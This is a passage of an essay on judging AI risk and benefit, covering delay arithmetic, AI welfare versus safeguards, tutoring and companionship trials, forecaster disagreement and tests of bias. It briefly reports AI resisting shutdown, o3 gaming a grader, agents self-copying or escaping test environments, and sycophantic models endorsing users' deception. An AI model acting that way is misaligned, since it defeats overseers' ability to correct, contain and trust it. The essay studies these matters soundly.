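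If the warnings did bring AI forward, the people who gave them made an impact error about how their listeners would respond. The result was not necessarily bad for everyone, though. By the earlier arithmetic, bringing a life-saving AI forward by a year benefits people now alive unless it adds more than 0.76 percentage points to the risk of extinction. But most of the early writers gave great weight to future generations, and by that standard almost any added risk would be too much.

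### Safeguards and the welfare of AIs

So far these calculations have counted only humans. If AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, some safeguards may harm them. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded in 2025 that there is a moderately strong tension between keeping AI safe and treating it well. They noted that developers confine AI systems, deceive them in tests, monitor them, change their values and shut them down, and that doing these things to a person would need a very strong justification.

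Some of these measures may be harmless even if AIs can suffer, though nobody knows which ones. An AI need not want what a person wants, so one with no wish to continue may lose little when someone switches it off.

Even a small harm to each AI could matter if there are enough of them. Suppose companies run ten billion copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a moral patient, and a safeguard harms each moral patient among them every year by a hundredth of the value of a year of human life. The expected harm is one million human life-years a year. If the safeguard cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected 328 million life-years, so it is easily worth having. With a thousand times as many copies, the harm would be a billion life-years a year, and the safeguard would do more harm than good.

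Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Even if AIs do suffer, he could still be right about control, and people would then face a real conflict between their own safety and the welfare of AIs.

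Suleyman's worry has some basis, since an AI that cared about its own welfare would have an extra reason to avoid being shut down. However, almost any goal gives an AI such a reason, so keeping quiet about welfare wouldn't remove the problem. Many protections also don't require telling a model anything about its importance. In 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers that make up a trained model) after retiring them. It cited safety as one reason, because a model that expects to be deleted may be more likely to resist being replaced. Suleyman's argument therefore works better against teaching models to put their own interests first than against protecting those interests.

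Concern for AIs is a reason not to confine them harshly, but it is also a reason to delay, because people would then have time to find out whether AIs can suffer before running billions of copies.

### Better tutors and lower grades

Many people who want to hurry expect AI to make the world much richer and healthier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, though he argues in the same essay for slowing down. But an AI that can do something useful doesn't necessarily make people better off. Power looms made cloth faster, for example, but they impoverished many hand-loom weavers.

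Tutoring is a good test because it is easy to believe that a tutor who knows every subject, never tires and costs almost nothing ought to help students learn. Researchers reported several large randomised trials in 2026, and four of them found quite different effects. The table gives these in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.26 would lift an average student above about 60 per cent of the others, and a loss of 0.37 would leave the student above only 36 per cent.

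| Trial | How students used AI | Effect on results (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,763 secondary pupils in Sierra Leone | Teachers brought it into maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Pupils could ask it for help while practising maths | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| 2,379 students at one American university | Students could consult a tutor on the course website | −0.29 to −0.37 |
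| 7,200 students at 19 universities | Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers were asked to use Google's AI in half of their weekly maths lessons. Google makes the tool, but it registered the trial plan in advance, and most of the students used the tool.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that nearly all the pupils in Tennessee tried the AI on their practice website, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Pupils gained about as much as they do from the same website without AI.

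Students at the American university did use the tutor, but Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for comments on the student's own work. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. The fall in grades may partly reflect missed coursework rather than lost knowledge, and the estimate for all courses together is statistically weak.

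This tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was already old, and better models may teach better. But they also give better answers, which makes it easier for students to skip the work. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 earlier studies and found that students did better while they had AI help, but results were mixed once they had to work alone.

The largest trial suggests that the way people use AI matters a great deal. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors decided what to build. Most of them made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, and scores rose on exams taken without AI. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the trial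 that found lower grades, instructors had also chosen the tutor's course materials and whether it taught directly or coached. The 19-university trial was too small to show which designs worked.

Sometimes one person benefits while another is harmed. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a trial in which AI could undermine learning and students felt less motivated. A school that counted only the hours its teachers saved would have judged the trial a success.

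The same could happen in medicine. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. If the optimists were right that AI would find a cure for everything, but only half of the people who needed the cures received them, a year's delay would cause 31 million deaths instead of 62 million. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points.

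## What would reveal a mistaken verdict on AI in time?

On the simplest count, a year's delay saves lives if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. People who argue about AI seldom give a figure like that. Giving one makes a mistake easier to catch, because it states in advance what would change their mind.

### Writing down the breaking point

An analyst can record the forecast and the verdict separately, then add the size, speed or distribution of effects at which the verdict would change. The planner could do this for the bypass in ten minutes. The road was worth £200,000 a year. If everything else goes as forecast, the road stops being worthwhile if drivers save fewer than 80,000 hours a year or if more than 300 homes can hear the lorries. Anyone could check both figures a year after the road opened.

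Arrhenius could have written in 1896 that he welcomed a few degrees of warming over 3,000 years but would reconsider if it came ten times faster. By 1908 he expected that warming within a few centuries, so by his own condition he would have had to ask whether speed mattered. A company that sells an AI tutor could likewise state in advance how far students' marks on unaided exams would have to fall for it to withdraw the product.

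Each breaking point assumes that the other figures hold. If drivers save slightly under 90,000 hours and slightly over 250 homes hear the road, neither figure has reached its limit, but the bypass now does more harm than good. So the analyst also has to recalculate the total from time to time. Breaking points also miss effects that nobody listed, such as the embankment damming the stream. People are tempted to move a limit once they get near it, so it helps to date the record, give a copy to an opponent, and write down what will happen if a figure passes its limit.

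### Same forecast, different values

The next test is to keep the forecast fixed and change the value judgment. Suppose ten workers each earn £30,000 a year, and AI raises the incomes of nine by 20 per cent and halves the income of the tenth. The nine gain £54,000 a year in total, and the tenth loses £15,000.

Someone who just adds up incomes will approve. Someone who thinks money matters more to people who have less will also approve, unless a pound lost counts more than 3.6 times as much as a pound gained. Someone who judges a society by its worst-off member, or who thinks it wrong to ruin a person without their consent for other people's benefit, will disapprove.

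By the same calculation, the tenth worker loses no income if the nine winners hand over 28 per cent of their gains. Most of these people can accept that result, though a worker who valued the job itself may not. The test is most useful for finding changes like this, which make a policy acceptable on several views. Counting the theories that support a policy is less useful, because anyone can add more theories that support their own position.

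Checking a verdict against several moral theories can miss a group that every theory on the list leaves out. The planner could have judged the bypass by five moral theories and left out the next village each time. Opponents should therefore choose some of the theories and say whose interests each one counts.

### If more would be bad, would less be good?

People tend to favour whatever they already have. In one study, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep their own service, and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

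In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this study and propose a way to detect such a bias in ethics. If someone thinks that a safe method of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, we can ask them whether lowering intelligence would do good. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is better than those nearby, because most points on a curve are not peaks. If they can't, they probably prefer the present level only because it already exists.

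There can be good reasons to leave a trait as it is. Evolution may have already settled on the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Changing the trait may do more harm than good, or risk a large loss for a small benefit. Some people also think we have no duty to create better-off people in place of those who would otherwise exist. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these is a good reason to oppose raising intelligence.

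Kass's bioethics council nearly applied the test to its own argument. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether people should then want shorter ones. It said it did not want shorter lives, but did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should have given a reason to think the present maximum lifespan is about right.

In a stricter version, the double reversal test, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing they will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But then it's hard to see why the same therapy would have been bad if there had never been any poison.

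These tests are designed to detect bias against change, so they can't detect bias in favour of it. Most people think a warmer planet and a colder one would both be bad, so the simple test marks them as possibly biased until they explain that farms and ports suit the present climate. Arrhenius wanted a change, so he would have passed without explaining anything.

On the pace of AI, the test is hardest for someone who opposes both slowing down and speeding up. People who want to pause or hurry pass it, because neither group thinks the present pace is ideal. The test also applies to control. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of their future should say whether they want humans to have more control than they do now. Hanson, who fears that people would use more control to stop change, should say whether humans ought to have less.

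The double test somewhat supports AI that helps with research. If an ageing population halved the number of scientists and AI assistants made up for the loss, few people would want to scrap the assistants once the number of scientists recovered. The double test gives much less support to AI that governs, since few people would accept AI rule as a remedy for a shortage of politicians. Bostrom and Ord say that the simple test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

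### Trying the argument on older machines

We can also restate an argument about AI as an argument about any technology. The argument for caution becomes that experts don't fully understand the technology and the harm could be great and hard to undo, so we should wait. The argument for haste becomes that the benefits are large, people adapt, and we can deal with the harms as they appear.

A cautious analyst would have raised a false alarm about recombinant DNA, radio dramas and the health of most IVF babies. An analyst who favored moving fast would have been right about all three, even allowing for the years in which clinics produced too many twins, but would have missed the harm from coal and machine guns that a cautious one would have warned about. For power looms, the answer depends on whether we judge by the effects on the weavers or on their grandchildren.

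That makes three false alarms for caution and two misses for haste, but these counts are weak evidence because the cases are famous. A fair test would draw technologies at random from an old archive and weigh each error by the harm it does. Suppose that nine alarms in ten are false, that heeding any alarm does one unit of harm, and that heeding the true one prevents 100. Someone who heeds all ten does 10 units of harm and prevents 100, despite being wrong nine times.

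If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record the mistake, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence about extinction risk. Past machines may also be a poor comparison for AI, because none of them searched for ways around their monitoring.

### Using something and being better off with it

Once people have a technology, its makers usually point to how many use it. Economists have found ways to check whether the users are better off.

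Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. From those who asked for less than $102, they chose a random group and paid them to stay off. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. The people who left watched more television alone, but also spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political opinions. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would lift an average person above about 54 per cent of the others.

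On average, participants wanted $180 to give up Facebook for a month. After a month away, they valued it at $14 to $18 less, according to the American Economic Association, and they continued to use it less. But many also said they had missed it. People might reasonably accept being slightly less happy in exchange for news and company, so the experiment doesn't prove that using Facebook was a mistake.

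The gains were smaller in larger experiments run before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. For Instagram, the gain was 0.041 standard deviations.

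Paying individuals to leave has a weakness, because everyone else stays. A student who is the only one to quit Instagram misses the party invitations, but if the whole university quit, the invitations would go somewhere else. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured the difference between quitting alone and quitting together in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

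The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while others stayed. They then asked how much the students would need if all the participating students at their university were being paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether each student would want payment for everyone to leave, or would give up money to make it happen. They said the mass departure would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at the university signed up.

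| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment that users wanted if other students were leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount that users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone left | 64% | 48% |
| Amount that non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

The average user would want to be paid to quit alone, but would pay to have everyone quit. Many students used the platforms mainly because being the only one missing was worse, and they mentioned fear of missing out more than any other motive. Someone who looked only at the payment users would want for quitting alone would conclude that TikTok made them better off.

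The students might simply have disliked big technology companies or phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, whose users aren't motivated by fear of missing out, and found that people wanted to keep them. The students also had to imagine a mass departure that they thought only about 45 per cent likely. Those who thought it more likely favoured it more, so the figures may understate how much users would gain from it.

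### Is AI worth what people pay for it?

Researchers have begun to make similar measurements of AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked representative samples of American adults how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The March average implies a total benefit to users of $172 billion a year. The median was $11.40, up from $3.40, so most of that benefit goes to a minority who value the tools highly.

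These answers, like the first row of the TikTok table, assume that everyone else keeps using AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for a trap by asking parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI service for their child's education. Parents offered over 60 per cent more if 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than if 20 per cent did.

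The researchers told some of the parents about a trial in which pupils with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 per cent worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they offered as much for the subscription as the others did. However, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer a world where no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of parents who had not heard about the trial, a difference that sales figures would not have shown.

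AI companionship has produced worse results in studies than its popularity suggests. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) reports that French adults who had at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days became lonelier, more isolated and less satisfied with their lives than a control group. Yet they enjoyed the conversations, according to Fortune (2026), which puts the study's size at 12,365 people. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a smaller trial with 296 first-term students, in which a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a randomly chosen student did help.

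In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how people can keep wanting something that does them little good. They adjusted the inner workings of one model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

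People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Meanwhile, they became sadder about parting from the AI, especially if it was warm. About 23 per cent of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Participants' mental health was no better with a warm AI than with a cold one.

That last result doesn't contradict the French one, because Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one kind of AI with another, whereas the French study compared AI conversations with ordinary life. But the French participants talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and people who choose to talk to one may gain more. None of these trials lasted longer than a month or so. They also provide little evidence about AI that writes software or looks for new drugs, which largely benefits people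 who never talk to it.

### Where the forecasters part ways

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. When a dispute is about events that have not happened, opponents can use what psychologists call adversarial collaboration, in which they work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Of the 22 participants, half were specialists worried about AI and half were sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

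The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the groups expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Neither group changed its view much during the discussions, although each came to understand the other's arguments.

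The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the long run. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become so powerful and whether people would respond in time. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that drastic change is rare and that predictions of it need strong evidence, while the worried group thought it natural for a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one.

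These are mostly differences in forecasts and in how to form them, not in values. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorted the arguments into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It similarly traced the disagreement about existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes, especially about whether anyone can design a complex system to behave as intended.

The Forecasting Research Institute had little chance of finding a clash of values, because it defined catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A comfortable world in which AIs make all the decisions would not count. To test the value premises, the organisers would have to give both groups the same forecast, such as that AIs take over and everyone lives well, and ask how bad that would be. They could also ask the same 22 people the old questions again, since the agents in the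 July 2026 incident did some of what the evaluators were supposed to look for.

### The tests against four old cases

The table gives the errors that each test would probably have caught in the cases of warming, machine guns, automation and IVF.

| Test | Warming | Machine guns | Automation | IVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a breaking point | The pace, by 1908 | Armies that did not shrink, by the 1870s | Wiener's date for mass unemployment, by 1969 | Fears for the babies' health, soon after 1978 |
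| Change the values | Too little thought for hot countries | Little, since both sides wanted fewer deaths | Promises that the weavers themselves would gain | The mixing of medical objections with moral ones |
| Reversal test | Nothing | Nothing | Some objections to any new machine | Some of the general unease |
| Try older technologies | Little | The hope that better weapons mean smaller armies | The fear that lost jobs never return | The fear of lasting uproar |
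| Measure welfare | The harm, but decades late | The deaths, once wars had begun | The weavers' falling pay, by the 1810s | The harm from twins, and later from secrecy about donors |
| Bring opponents together | The missing harms to coasts and farms | The likely response of governments | Wiener's neglect of cheaper goods | Little, since Kass already knew the facts |

Bringing in people with different knowledge seems to be the most useful test for warming, as the 1963 meeting on carbon dioxide showed. But no test would have shown that Kass was wrong about embryos.

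The table makes the tests look better than they are. We can easily set Arrhenius a limit on the pace of warming because we know that the pace was his biggest mistake. In 1896 he might have chosen a limit on crop yields, which would have reassured him for decades. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he told the outcome thought it had been more predictable than others did, and seemed unaware that knowing it had influenced them. The table also leaves out the false alarms these tests would have raised about correct verdicts.

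### What should change minds about AI

The best protection against hindsight bias is to state in advance what evidence would show a verdict to be mistaken. The next table does this for the value premises of the AI safety case and for the premise about delay, which is partly about value.

| Premise | Evidence that should strengthen it | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be very bad | Signs that humanity could otherwise have a long and happy future | For the deaths themselves, almost none; for the lost future, signs that it would have been short or miserable |
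| Losing control would be very bad even if everyone lived | Governments treat people worse once they stop needing their work; people who hand decisions to AI want them back and can't get them | People who can take decisions back easily choose not to, after trying both; good treatment lasts where people have no power to demand it |
| What misaligned AIs would do or experience has little worth | AIs' apparent concern for others disappears when no grader rewards it; better theories of consciousness rule AIs out | AIs keep humane aims when they think nobody is watching; better theories find that they can be happy |
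| The benefits lost through delay are smaller than the risk avoided | Extra time measurably reduces misbehaviour; cures reach few of the people who need them | Safety research stalls during a pause; death rates fall quickly wherever people get new treatments |

Some of this evidence already exists. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it thought the grader wanted, which slightly strengthens the premise about misaligned AIs. An AI's statement that it is or isn't happy should count for very little, because developers can train a model to produce either statement.

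Evidence will not change some parts of these premises, such as the value many people place on self-government for its own sake. Finding these parts early is useful because the two sides can then stop waiting for evidence and look for an arrangement both could accept.

### When the mistake can't be undone

Most of these tests depend on seeing some effects and changing course. That fails if the effect is extinction or a government that nobody can remove. An early sign can still help, but only if people have time to act on it. Suppose a sign appears nine months before it becomes too late to stop a disaster. If a company takes four months to notice and disclose it, and a government then takes six months to respond, the response comes a month too late. Such delays are realistic, given that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of its incidents from May and June 2026.

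The most practical safeguard is therefore to agree on the response in advance, so that an agreed sign automatically stops a test or release. In the example, that would cut the government's six months to a few days. The signs should be small events, such as an agent escaping its test environment, because large ones may come too late. This will stop some harmless projects, but developers can restart them.

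Developers can also release a model to a few users first, practise shutting it down, and avoid publishing the weights of a model they might later need to recall. Hospitals and power companies can keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a while. Keeping those staff costs money every year and seems wasteful until they are needed, so it will probably require a law. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI will be safe forever, so demanding such proof is not practical.

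A delay does irreversible harm too, but a government can review a pause every few months and end it if safety work has stalled, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### When AI has shaped the approval

People may come to approve of AI because they live with it, and AI may also influence their judgment by talking to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users had deceived someone or broken the law. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a quarrel, yet they still trusted and preferred that AI.

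Opinions about AI itself can also shift. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI rather than a cold one raised people's belief that AIs are really conscious by about 5 points out of 100. One conversation had no such effect. A company could therefore change what people think they owe AIs by making its model warmer or colder, even unintentionally.

As a safeguard, researchers can adapt that trial by assigning people at random to AIs with different manners, then asking them all the same questions about how AI should be used and governed. If the answers depend on which AI people used, part of their approval comes from the AI's manner. Such trials are cheap enough to repeat every year. They can't detect an influence that all the AIs share, so they also need a comparison group of people who use little or no AI. Such people are getting harder to find now that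 about 115 million American adults use chatbots, and those who still avoid chatbots are unusual.

Survey organisations should record people's opinions and reasons now, and ask the same people again later. They can also pay some users to stop using AI for a month before answering, as researchers did with Facebook, though a month won't undo habits of thought that took ten years to form. Neither the AI companies nor their models should run these surveys.

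Judgments of AI can also rely less on approval. A flattering AI can persuade a student that he has learned a great deal, but an exam taken without computers would test whether he has. Death rates, hours spent with friends and the number of people who get a new medicine are similarly hard to exaggerate. Schools, hospitals and statistical offices already collect many of these figures. Governments could publish now which figures they will use to judge AI, before years of living with it change their view of what matters.
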